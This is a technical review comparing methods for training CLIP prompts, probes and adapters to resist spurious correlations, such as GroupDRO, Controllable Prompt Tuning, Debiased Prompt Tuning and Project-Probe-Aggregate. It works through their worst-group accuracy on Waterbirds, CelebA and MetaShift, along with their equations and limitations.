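GroupDRO can fail on networks that memorise their training data. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on CelebA until it fitted every training image, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both GroupDRO and ordinary training. Training loss was near zero in every group, so GroupDRO had no group to emphasise. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, and worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with GroupDRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Soft prompts should have less of this problem, because a text prompt on CLIP ViT-L/14 produces a linear classifier on 768 image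 features, and such a classifier can hardly memorise CelebA's 162,770 training images.

### GroupDRO on soft prompts

Jiang and colleagues trained CoOp prompts with GroupDRO, using the same six backbones, learning rate and number of epochs as for their ordinary CoOp prompts. The table shows worst-group accuracy and the gain, in points, over ordinary training.

| Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
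|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.4% (+29.0) | 88.9% (+65.0) | 92.8% (+2.0) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.8% (+40.5) | 91.1% (+58.9) | 84.6% (+3.1) |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 84.4% (+29.7) | 90.6% (+61.7) | 89.2% (+6.1) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 83.7% (+34.6) | 88.5% (+56.3) | 86.8% (+3.7) |
| BLIP | 80.1% (+34.6) | 91.6% (+62.7) | 90.8% (+3.1) |
| ALIGN | 66.5% (+40.2) | 88.9% (+66.7) | – |

The missing ALIGN score is the one that looks like a copying error. On Waterbirds and CelebA, every prompt trained with GroupDRO also beat the zero-shot classifier on the same backbone, by 6 to 27 points on CelebA. Contrastive adapters' scores already implied that the frozen image embeddings contain enough information to classify the minority groups. The prompts' scores show that the text encoder can also turn a prompt into a classifier that uses that information.

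The comparison changes more than the loss, however, because Jiang and colleagues used group labels to train and validate their GroupDRO prompts but did neither with their ordinary prompts. The difference in validation can't explain much on CelebA, where Zhu and colleagues chose an ordinary CoOp checkpoint by worst-group accuracy and still got only 26.7%. It may explain a lot on Waterbirds. Phan and colleagues, who apparently chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy for both losses, found that GroupDRO raised a prompt's score from 64.6% to 76.7% on ResNet-50 and from 84.3% to 90.5% on ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. These gains of 12 and 6 points are better estimates of the loss's own effect.

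Losses other than GroupDRO may also work. Jiang and colleagues designed their own rule for weighting groups when the group labels are guessed. With true labels, it reached 87.1% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 92.3% on MetaShift, all within a point of GroupDRO.

An even simpler method would be to fix the weights before training, for example by sampling equally from every group. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on fully trained ResNet-50s and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. They also proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some fixed weighting has the GroupDRO solution among its optima. This proof applies to linear probes, whose loss is convex, but generally not to soft prompts, whose loss is usually non-convex because the context vectors pass through the text encoder.

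### How Controllable Prompt Tuning balances the groups

Phan and colleagues argue that a method focused on the worst group can neglect the others, and that a few wrongly labelled images can keep one group's loss high. Their method, Controllable Prompt Tuning (CPT), computes each step from the gradients of all the groups.

CPT starts from the vector of group losses $(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K)$ and the gradient of each one. The update is a weighted sum of these gradients,

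$$d(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla \ell_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

and training subtracts a small multiple of $d(w)$ from the context vectors. What remains is to choose the weights *w*.

To make the losses more equal, CPT turns them into proportions and measures the entropy, which is highest when all the proportions are the same:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

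Differentiating the entropy gives a direction that raises it fastest when subtracted from the parameters:

$$d_{\text{ent}} = \sum_k p_k\,(\log p_k + H)\,\nabla \ell_k$$

The coefficient of $\nabla\ell_k$ is positive for groups with high losses and negative for groups with low ones. Following this direction alone would be a mistake, because the losses can be equal and still high. For example, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image has the same loss on every group.

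CPT therefore looks for allowed weights whose update points as far as possible along $d_{\text{ent}}$, subject to two limits:

$$\max_w\ d(w)\cdot d_{\text{ent}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} d(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_k \ge 0 & \text{for the group with the highest loss}\\ d(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_k \ge d_{\text{ent}}\cdot\nabla\ell_k & \text{for every other group} \end{cases}$$

To a first approximation, the upper limit stops a step from raising the highest loss. The lower limit allows the other losses to rise, but no faster than they would along $d_{\text{ent}}$. With four groups, this is a small linear program that standard software solves at every step. Once the losses are nearly equal, CPT gives every group the same weight.

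In the invented example, the majority loss is 0.24 and the minority loss is 0.85, so the coefficients in $d_{\text{ent}}$ are −0.14 and +0.14. The program would put all the weight on the minority group, but the limit that protects the majority reduces the minority's share to 52%. One step with these weights raises the minority margin from −0.30 to zero and lowers the majority margin from 1.30 to 1.20. Putting all the weight on the minority group would raise its margin more, but would lower the majority margin much more.

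The control vector $c$ adjusts the balance between groups. CPT multiplies each group's loss $\ell_k$ by a chosen number $c_k$ before balancing, so it evens out the products $c_k\ell_k$, and the losses themselves end up roughly proportional to $1/c_k$. Doubling a group's $c_k$ halves its target loss relative to the others. When all the $c_k$ are equal, the target is equal losses, which usually mean similar accuracies but don't guarantee them.

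### CPT's scores with CLIP on Waterbirds

Phan and colleagues compared training soft prompts with training only the last layer or layers of the backbone. The averages are weighted, and ViT-L/14 uses 336-pixel images.

| Trained part and loss | ResNet-50, worst | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, ordinary | 64.6% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| Prompt, GroupDRO | 76.7% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 95.8% |
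| Prompt, CPT with equal *c* | 79.8% | 81.8% | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Prompt, CPT favouring large groups | 78.4% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| Last layers, GroupDRO | 73.7% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Last layers, CPT's loss | 82.8% | 85.8% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Contrastive adapter | 82.5% | 88.2% | 85.3% | 94.5% |

CPT's loss worked better for training the last layers than for training prompts, by three points on ResNet-50 and one on ViT-L/14. Prompts have the advantage of far fewer trainable parameters, with 8,192 on ResNet-50 compared with about 14.8 million for the last layers.

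Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter, which is trained without group labels, has higher worst-group and average accuracy than the CPT prompt on ResNet-50. On ViT-L/14 the order is reversed, and the prompt's worst-group accuracy is 6.6 points higher.

CPT also beat GroupDRO on ResNet-101 (78.9% against 74.0%) and ViT-B/16 (89.2% against 85.5%), so its advantage is consistent within these experiments. But the advantage does not hold across papers, since Jiang and colleagues' GroupDRO prompt scored 83.7% on ResNet-50, about four points above CPT on the same backbone and dataset. How researchers set up and tune GroupDRO evidently matters as much as the choice between it and CPT.

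A test with wrong class labels suggests similar variation. With 20% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, CPT on ResNet-50 reached 75.1% and ordinary prompt training reached 70.4%. The ordinary prompt scored almost six points lower with clean labels, so differences of a few points between separate experiments mean little. A linear probe trained on the same noisy labels also scored 70.4%. That result is strong evidence against the 7.9% that other papers report for the ResNet-50 probe with clean labels, and it suggests that prompts and probes are about equally robust in this setting.

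### The headline scores come from another network

Phan and colleagues got CPT's best-known scores, 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, with visual prompts on ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer separate from CLIP. Ordinary prompt training on the same model gave 64.4% and 58.3%. These results confirm that the loss matters, but they can't show what a text encoder contributes, because the model doesn't have one.

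Prompts aren't essential to the gains. CPT's loss raised the worst-group accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-50 to 91.9% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, nearly the same as the Vision Transformer with prompts. Phan and colleagues say they introduced prompting to reduce the resources needed to scale the method. The length of the visual prompt made little difference, as worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with one vector per layer and 93.9% with 16.

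The ablation on MetaShift removed the entropy term and used the plain average of the group gradients. It used the version of MetaShift whose test images show cats and dogs near shelves.

| Training | ResNet-50, all weights | ViT-B/16, visual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| Equal weight for every group | 62.8% | 74.7% |
| CPT | 76.9% | 77.0% |

For the ResNet, equal weights hardly helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from the entropy term. For the visual prompts, equal weights provided about 10 of the 12 points gained. The remaining 2.3 points are less than the equal-weight score's standard deviation between runs, which is 2.5. Much of CPT's method may therefore be unnecessary when only a small prompt is trainable, though nobody seems to have run the same ablation on CLIP's text prompts.

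### What group labels cost

The main drawback of these methods is labeling. GroupDRO and CPT need a label for the spurious attribute of every training image, and CelebA has 162,770 training images. Waterbirds is an unusually easy case because its creators pasted in the backgrounds and already knew what they were. Labels also protect only against attributes that someone thought to label. A prompt balanced over gender could still rely on age or lighting. Sagawa and colleagues report some success with imperfectly specified groups, but a dataset's owners must at least suspect the right kind of shortcut.

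Training a prompt takes relatively little computation. With image embeddings computed in advance, Jiang and colleagues trained a prompt with GroupDRO on CelebA in 10.5 minutes, compared with 270 minutes for a contrastive adapter.

Average accuracy usually falls. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues' average fell from 94.4% to 91.0%, which is about 680 more mistakes among 19,962 test images. But the prompt classified at least 117 more of the 180 blond men correctly, if they were the worst group under ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the same paper's average rose from 90.8% to 91.9%, but this is probably a plain average, which gives the minority groups more weight. In Phan and colleagues' weighted averages, GroupDRO lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on ViT-L/14 and 4.7 on ResNet-50.

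CPT's control vector can recover some of the lost average accuracy. On ViT-L/14, giving the two largest groups more weight, with *c* = (2, 1, 1, 1.5), raised the average from 95.6% to 97.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 90.2%. Raising a small group's weight can also lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, with a network other than CLIP, doubling the weight of blond men raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6% after one epoch. But accuracy for non-blond men fell to 91.1%, which made them the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy fell slightly.

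Each setting of *c* also needs its own prompt. The prompts are small enough to store hundreds of them, but changing the balance means choosing a new vector and training another prompt from scratch. Phan and colleagues suggest training a second network that would take *c* as input and output a suitable prompt.

### An adversary that guesses gender

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) had earlier used demographic labels for a different purpose in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, to try to stop searches such as "a photo of a smart person" from favouring one gender. They put two trainable vectors in front of the query and kept CLIP ViT-B/16 frozen. CLIP scores how similar each face is to a list of such queries. They trained a small network, the adversary, to predict the person's gender from those scores alone, while training the vectors to make its predictions fail.

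The prompt could defeat the adversary by simply making the scores meaningless. Training against the adversary alone reduced bias the most, but it also cut the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked in the top five from 85.9% to 64.2%. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary image-caption pairs. With this loss, the share was 88.5%, and the main bias measure, MaxSkew, still fell from 0.233 to 0.113. MaxSkew is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented gender's share of the top 1,000 images and its target share. If the target were half, the change would correspond to a drop in that gender's share from about 63% to 56%.

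This measures who appears in search results, not worst-group accuracy, which can't be computed here because the faces aren't labelled as smart or not. Balancing search results can also conflict with accuracy. In the CelebA test set, 20% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A perfect classifier would return mostly women for "blond", while one that labelled the same share of women and men as blond would be wrong about at least 9% of the women or 9% of the men. Berg and colleagues therefore restrict the method to queries that ought to be unrelated to gender.

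Work on this kind of bias still uses the prompt array as a standard comparison, most recently *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026). *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports both skew and how well the scores rank correct images above incorrect ones in the worst group. A method that evens out search results by making them less accurate would do poorly on the worst-group measure.

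### Medical images

More recent work with known group labels has moved towards medical diagnosis, where hospitals may already record patients' sex and ethnicity. In *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that CPT leaves bias behind because it balances losses without separating the sensitive attribute from the disease. Their method, DualFairVL, processes the two separately, using one text about the disease and another about the patient's attribute. It then subtracts part of the attribute's direction from the disease embedding and uses the result to help create image prompts that depend on each patient's scan.

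The subtraction deliberately removes only part of the shared component. For a single attribute text whose embedding has squared length *s*, it removes *s*/(*s* + 60) of that component. This would be under 2% if the embeddings had length one, as they do in CLIP's cosine comparison, so the step can matter only if it uses longer, unscaled embeddings. The rest of the separation has to come from the image side, which accounts for much of the method's complexity. DualFairVL trains 3.6 million parameters, nearly 300 times as many as CPT's prompt for ViT-L/14. Xia and colleagues report better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on eight medical datasets, but these results can't be compared directly with CPT's scores on Waterbirds.

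*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) trains small additions to the network's weights instead of prompts. Its loss penalizes the accuracy gap between the most and least accurate groups. The gradient of this penalty pushes the worst group's accuracy up and the best group's accuracy down, so training can reduce the penalty by making diagnoses worse for patients in the best group. Raising a group's loss can't reduce the GroupDRO objective, which is the highest group loss.

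## Training prompts with inferred groups

Few image collections record the background of every photograph, so several methods guess the groups. These pseudo-group labels can come from CLIP's own zero-shot predictions or from the mistakes of a deliberately biased classifier. Prompts and probes trained on the best guesses come within about three points of the worst-group accuracy that true group labels give on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. The two main methods still rely on human knowledge of the shortcut. One needs the shortcut's name, and the other needs group labels for the validation set.

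### Labelling the attribute with CLIP

Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), by Jiang and colleagues, first uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for the spurious attribute instead of the class. For Waterbirds, the user writes one text for each kind of background, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and CLIP labels each training image with the closer text. Combining these labels with the known classes gives the inferred groups.

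This can work even when CLIP is bad at the task, because backgrounds may be easier to recognise than kinds of bird. On ViT-L/14, CLIP's background labels were right for at least 72.0% of images in every Waterbirds group, while its zero-shot bird labels were right for only 43.2% of the worst group. Its gender labels were at least 97.1% accurate in every CelebA group, and its indoor/outdoor labels at least 85.3% in every MetaShift group. The ResNet-50 figures were within four percentage points of these.

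### How DPT weights the groups

DPT then trains an ordinary CoOp prompt with a weighted loss. Write $N_g$ for the number of images in inferred group *g*, and $\bar p_g$ for the average probability that the current prompt gives to the correct class in that group. Each image in the group gets a weight

$$\hat w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

The factor $1/N_g$ removes the advantage of large groups, and the exponential raises the weight of groups that the prompt classifies badly. The setting η controls how strongly it does so. DPT next rescales the weights so that the images of each class have a total weight of one:

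$$\hat w_g \leftarrow \frac{\hat w_g}{\sum_{k} \hat w_k N_k}$$

where the sum runs over the groups of the same class. Here is the calculation for waterbirds, using the true group sizes, η = 5 and invented probabilities.

| | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,057 | 56 |
| Average probability of the correct class | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| exp[5 × (1 − probability)] | 1.65 | 20.09 |
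| Divided by the group size | 0.00156 | 0.359 |
| Weight per image after rescaling | 0.00007 | 0.0165 |
| Share of the class's total weight | 7.6% | 92.4% |

Each waterbird on land counts about 230 times as much as a waterbird on water. The last row depends only on η and the two probabilities, because the group sizes cancel out. If the prompt did equally well on both groups, each would get half of the weight. With η = 10, waterbirds on land would get 99.3% of it. Jiang and colleagues found that η values between 5 and 10 worked well and that extremely large values could do harm.

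DPT recalculates the weights for every batch. A batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains, on average, fewer than one waterbird on land, so a single batch gives a very noisy estimate. DPT therefore moves each weight only 30% of the way towards its new value. If the weights started equal and the probabilities in the example stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 63% of the weight after one batch and 85% after five.

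Because of the rescaling, DPT can shift weight between groups within a class but not from one class to the other. GroupDRO has no such restriction and can put nearly all of its weight on a single group.

### DPT's scores

On ViT-L/14, DPT's worst-group accuracy was 86.5% on Waterbirds, 88.4% on CelebA and 93.8% on MetaShift. Jiang and colleagues' GroupDRO prompts, trained with true labels, were within about a point of each figure. On ResNet-50, DPT scored 81.2%, 90.0% and 87.7% on the same three datasets.

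The results held up on the other four backbones, with 77% to 83% on Waterbirds and 88% to 91% on CelebA. The one clear exception was ALIGN on MetaShift, where DPT's 84.6% was below the zero-shot classifier's 89.2%, a difference of about three images of outdoor cats. On Waterbirds, DPT beat GroupDRO by 10 points with ALIGN and by three with BLIP. Inferred labels shouldn't be better than true ones, so either DPT's weighting suits these backbones better or Jiang and colleagues' GroupDRO baseline needed more tuning.

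DPT had the best worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 among the methods that Jiang and colleagues list as using no group labels at all. On Waterbirds, the method of You and colleagues (88.2%) and the contrastive adapter (86.9%) scored higher, but both use group labels for validation. Neither lead is large, since the sampling error of each score is about 1.3 points if the worst group has 642 test images. On CelebA, DPT was nearly four points ahead of both.

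### How accurate the labels have to be

Jiang and colleagues also trained prompts with the same weighting rule but with labels from other sources. In one case, they used k-means to divide the image embeddings into as many clusters as the attribute has values. In another, they treated the images that an ordinarily trained classifier gets wrong as the minority of their class. For each dataset, the table gives the labels' lowest accuracy on any group, followed by the worst-group accuracy of the resulting prompt on ViT-L/14.

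| Source of labels | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, prompt | CelebA, labels | CelebA, prompt | MetaShift, labels | MetaShift, prompt | Mean of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 17.9% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 83.9% | 13.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% |
| Training errors | 16.1% | 63.2% | 16.5% | 55.6% | 40.3% | 91.6% | 70.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.0% | 86.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 93.8% | 89.6% |
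| True labels | 100% | 87.1% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 89.2% |

Training with CLIP's labels scores slightly higher overall than training with the true ones, but only because of MetaShift, where the difference is about one cat image. MetaShift hardly tests label quality, since the prompt did as well with clustering's labels as with the true ones, even though clustering got 87% of one group wrong. Label quality matters a great deal on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, training with clustering's labels even scored lower than ordinary CoOp training.

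DPT came within a point of true group labels on Waterbirds, which is surprising because CLIP's inferred groups were only 72% accurate. If CLIP had been right about 72% of both kinds of waterbird, the inferred group of waterbirds on land would have contained about 40 real members and 296 waterbirds that were actually on water. Giving the two inferred groups equal weight would then have raised the real minority's share of the class weight from 5% to only 7%, compared with 50% under true labels. DPT could hardly have done so well with that weighting, so CLIP presumably made most of its mistakes elsewhere, for example among the landbirds.

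For a small inferred group, precision (the share of its members that really belong there) can therefore matter more than the share of real members it includes. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, for example, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) inferred gender on CelebA without naming it. Their labels were right for only 50.3% of one training group, apparently blond men, but for 98.7% of blond women. Given CelebA's group sizes, the inferred group of blond men would contain about 698 real blond men and 297 blond women, a precision of 70%. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with these labels and 89.8% with true ones.

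### Finding the groups through a classifier's mistakes

Methods that don't name the attribute usually start from a classifier's errors. JTT (Just Train Twice), for example, trains an ordinary classifier and then a second one with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. You et al. similarly begin by training CLIP's last projection layer in the ordinary way and collecting the misclassified training images. They then retrain the layer to pull each of these images towards the centre of its class. The assumption is that a classifier that relies on the background will misclassify the images with the wrong background. But if the classifier has also learned a good deal about birds, it will classify some of those images correctly, and some of its errors will have nothing to do with the background.

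Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), from Zhu and colleagues, makes the first classifier more biased on purpose. It takes the text embeddings of the class names, stacks them as the rows of a matrix *Z*, and removes their directions from every image embedding *x*:

$$x' = \big(I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z\big)\,x$$

PPA removes the class directions to make a classifier less robust, unlike Orth-Proj, which removes the background direction to make one more robust. Removing them leaves 766 of 768 dimensions for two classes on ViT-L/14. PPA then trains a linear classifier on $x'$, correcting for unequal class sizes, and puts the images this classifier gets wrong into a separate group within each class.

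Zhu and colleagues support this step with a result about linear regression. Let γ be the weight of the spurious feature before the projection and γ′ its weight afterwards. Then

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^{\top} r_o}{r_s^{\top} r_s}$$

where $r_o$ is the removed features' contribution to the prediction and $r_s$ is the spurious feature, both after subtracting whatever the remaining core features can explain. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated. In an extreme case, the bird alone determines a label of ±1 and the projection removes every trace of the bird. If the background matches the label in 95% of images, its weight then goes from zero to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

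The formula assumes that the projection removes only core features. But the text embedding of "waterbird" probably also contains something about water, so removing it would remove part of the shortcut too. The 766 remaining dimensions surely still describe the bird to some extent. Whether the step helps therefore has to be tested, and Zhu and colleagues measured how well different methods find the worst group in the Waterbirds training set with ResNet-50.

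| Method | Share of the worst group found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot errors, as in contrastive adapters | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 26, 44 and 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. PPA found only one more than JTT, but it selected about 102 images, while JTT selected 183.

### Training on groups and merging them

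PPA's second classifier predicts the inferred group instead of the class, so a two-class task has four outputs. If $h_g(x)$ is the score for group *g* and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images, the loss for an image in group *g* is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(h_g(x) + \kappa \ln \beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\big(h_{g'}(x) + \kappa \ln \beta_{g'}\big)}$$

The added terms account for how common each group is, so the scores don't have to reflect it. With true groups and κ = 1, the term is −0.32 for landbirds on land and −4.45 for waterbirds on land. PPA drops these terms at prediction time, which in effect raises the score for waterbirds on land by 4.13 relative to landbirds on land.

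Finally, PPA adds up the weight vectors of the groups in each class. This gives one vector per class, and the finished classifier needs no group labels or group predictions.

An ablation on ResNet-50 shows what each part contributes to a linear probe's worst-group accuracy.

| Biased classifier | Correction for group size | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With projection | No | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
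| Without projection | Yes | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| With projection | Yes | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| None, true group labels | Yes | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The correction is essential on Waterbirds and CelebA. The projection adds 21 points on CelebA but less than three on the other two datasets. With both, training on inferred groups works nearly as well as training on the true ones.

PPA's worst-group accuracy also stayed high when Zhu and colleagues gave random group labels to some of the training images, as long as their share was below 10%. Even this little noise can make a small group's labels much less accurate. If the labels were otherwise correct, 10% noise would mislabel about 53 waterbirds on water as waterbirds on land. That group has only 56 images, so its precision would fall to about 50%, close to PPA's 44%.

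### What the optimality result covers

Zhu and colleagues also claim that their rule is Bayes optimal, meaning that no other classifier could have a lower expected balanced group error, which is the average of the groups' error rates. A classifier that minimises this average can still have low accuracy on its worst group. For example, accuracies of 99%, 99%, 99% and 80% give a lower balanced error than 93% in all four groups.

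The result also assumes that the groups are correct and that the classifier has learned their exact probabilities. Even then, the proof contains an error. It correctly derives that the best class is the one with the largest

$$\sum_{g \in \text{class}} \frac{P(g \mid x)}{\beta_g} \;\propto\; \sum_{g \in \text{class}} \exp\big(h_g(x) - \ln\beta_g\big)$$

But the next line drops the exponential and adds the scores $h_g(x) - \ln\beta_g$ directly, as if the two sums were proportional. They are not, and they can favour different classes. Suppose the terms in the correct sum, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.60 for waterbird on land, 0.01 for waterbird on water, 0.20 for landbird on land and 0.19 for landbird on water. The correct rule adds the terms within each class and predicts waterbird, by 0.61 to 0.39. Adding their logarithms gives −5.1 for waterbird and −3.3 for landbird, so PPA would predict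 landbird.

The result holds if each adjusted score is the sum of a part for the class and a part for the attribute, $h_{y,a}(x) - \ln\beta_{y,a} = u_y(x) + v_a(x)$, because both rules then choose the class with the highest $u_y(x)$. The scores would have this form if the evidence about the bird and the evidence about the background were independent within each group. Waterbirds may nearly meet this condition, because its images combine separate pictures of birds and places. In photographs of real scenes, the light or the distance could affect both kinds of evidence.

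Zhu and colleagues chose κ from five values between 0.8 and 1.2. Fixing κ at 1, the value in the theory, lowered the ResNet-50 probe's worst-group accuracy by at most 1.6 points on the three datasets.

### Probe, prompt and adapter under one loss

PPA's second step works with any classifier that produces a score for each group, so Zhu and colleagues tried it with a linear probe, CoOp and an adapter. They started all three from the hand-written prompt and trained them with the same optimiser and learning rate. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

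| Backbone | Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| | CoOp | 87.4% | 85.6% | 93.7% |
| | Adapter | 83.3% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| | CoOp | 83.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| | Adapter | 78.2% | 91.5% | 87.7% |

This is the best available comparison of prompts and probes because it changes the classifier while keeping the loss and the inferred groups the same. The choice of classifier matters much less than the choice of loss. On ViT-L/14, the gap between the best and worst of the three classifiers is 4.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.8 on CelebA, compared with 13 and 28 points after ordinary training.

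Prompts no longer have an advantage over probes. The probe had higher worst-group accuracy in five of the six comparisons, and CoOp's 0.2-point lead in the sixth amounts to about one image. The text encoder seemed to give modest protection on Waterbirds under ordinary training, but this disappears once the loss protects the small groups directly. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, CoOp also had lower average accuracy than the probe (88.3% against 91.0%), so its lower worst-group accuracy didn't come with a gain in average accuracy.

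We would expect this result from the form of the classifier. In this experiment, each group had its own 16 context vectors in front of the class name, for a total of 49,152 trainable numbers on ViT-L/14, while the probe had 3,072. But PPA adds the text embeddings of a class's groups together, so the result is a linear classifier that a probe could also represent. With a good loss and enough data, building the classifier from text encoder outputs can only lower accuracy, if it has any effect.

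The experiment used a single learning rate, which may suit one kind of classifier better than another. CoOp's deficit on CelebA probably comes more from the training procedure than from a limit of prompts, since DPT reached 88.4% with a CoOp prompt on the same backbone. Zhu and colleagues' hand-written prompts for CelebA, which contrast "blond hair" with "non-blond hair", had a worst-group accuracy of 27.0% on ViT-L/14, far below the 62.1% and 82.9% in other papers. Ordinary CoOp training did not noticeably lower worst-group accuracy from that baseline, so how much a learned prompt loses on CelebA depends heavily on the wording of the prompt it replaces.

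Another reason Zhu and colleagues recommend the probe is that it takes less compute to train, because training doesn't involve the text encoder. But a prompt with a shared context also works with new class names, a benefit that can't be measured on these datasets.

### How far "without annotations" holds

Jiang and colleagues describe DPT in their paper's title as debiasing "without annotations", and their comparison lists it as using no group labels for training or validation. The experiment on label sources suggests that CLIP's predicted labels replaced the true ones in both sets. But someone still has to know the shortcut and describe it in words, and CLIP has to be able to recognise the attribute. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both requirements. They suggest that the method mainly suits known social biases, such as age, gender and skin colour, or problems where experts already suspect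 a cause. A mark left by one hospital's scanner would be difficult because experts might not know about it and CLIP might not recognise it.

Naming the wrong attribute would probably leave the prompt about as biased as ordinary training does. Zhao and colleagues tested the extreme case by training visual prompts on ViT-B/16 with random attribute labels. Worst-group accuracy was 75.3% on Waterbirds and 68.5% on CelebA, compared with 75.0% and 67.4% from ordinary training and about 90% on both datasets with true labels.

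The wording of the attribute may be less of a problem. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) presents a different method that also depends on texts about the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-B/32, the method scored about the same whether the text was just the attribute's name or a full sentence containing it. This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared only two templates on one dataset and did not include DPT.

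PPA, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to name the attribute for training, but choosing checkpoints as Zhu and colleagues did still requires identifying the shortcut and labelling it in the validation images. This is much less work than labelling the training set (about 1,200 images instead of 4,800 on Waterbirds), but it removes most of the benefit of not having to name the attribute.

The exception is BAR, the dataset of human actions that has no validation set. On ViT-L/14, PPA's worst-group accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary probe. All of the BAR scores match whole numbers of the 82 test images of people throwing, so this lead is probably two photographs. On ResNet-50, PPA led the ordinary probe by 18 photographs but the zero-shot classifier by only two. PPA can evidently work without validation groups, but BAR can't show how much accuracy it would lose without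 them on Waterbirds or CelebA. Choosing checkpoints on those datasets by CLIP's guessed groups, or by worst-class accuracy, would test this.

Other researchers now distinguish more carefully between levels of access to group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) focuses on methods that need no group labels in the training or validation set. *ProME* (2026) ranks its method only against others with the same access. It counts the use of validation group labels as access whether they are used to fit the classifier or to select it.

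### Later comparisons and a dataset with two shortcuts

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of DPT or PPA. Zhao and colleagues include PPA in their main comparison, but they took its scores from the original paper. Their PPA row also mixes two backbones, with the 87.2% on Waterbirds coming from the ViT-L/14 probe and the 91.1% on CelebA from the ResNet-50 probe.

Their own method, D2CP, scored 90.8% and 91.8%. It trains a diffusion model that breaks each image into separate concepts, then treats the concepts that most strongly influence a biased classifier as the spurious attribute. Its 0.7-point lead over PPA on CelebA is weak evidence that the method is better, because the two results come from different networks. On Waterbirds, D2CP also uses a second set of groups inferred by an earlier method, XRM, and it scored 83.3% without them. Like PPA, it uses true validation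 groups to choose a checkpoint, although Zhao and colleagues class it as a method without group labels.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) criticize such labels in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, arguing that many supposedly annotation-free methods for frozen models only change who names the attribute, from a person to a language model. They tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and an accompanying object are misleading. A plain linear probe on CLIP's embeddings reached 38.7% worst-group accuracy, but a probe trained after PRISM, a method that removes attribute directions proposed by a language model, reached 3.2%. Supplying the two true attributes raised PRISM's score to only 17.7%. The text directions for background and object had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so Mertia and colleagues think that removing one direction leaves part of the other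 behind.

They did not test DPT or PPA, and the result doesn't transfer directly. DPT uses the attribute's name to sort images into groups and removes nothing from the embeddings, so overlapping directions would harm it only by causing wrong group labels. On UrbanCars, the difficulty would instead come from having two attributes. If a user named only the background, the groups could be used to balance the background, but the accompanying object would remain a shortcut. Naming both would give eight groups, some so small that a few wrongly labeled images could outnumber the real members. Jiang and colleagues write that DPT extends easily to several attributes, but each of their three datasets has only one.

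PPA would have trouble with two shortcuts for another reason: it divides each class only into images the biased classifier gets right and images it gets wrong. A car with a misleading background and a car with a misleading object could end up in the same group. Either could also end up in the majority group if its other cue still pointed to the right class.

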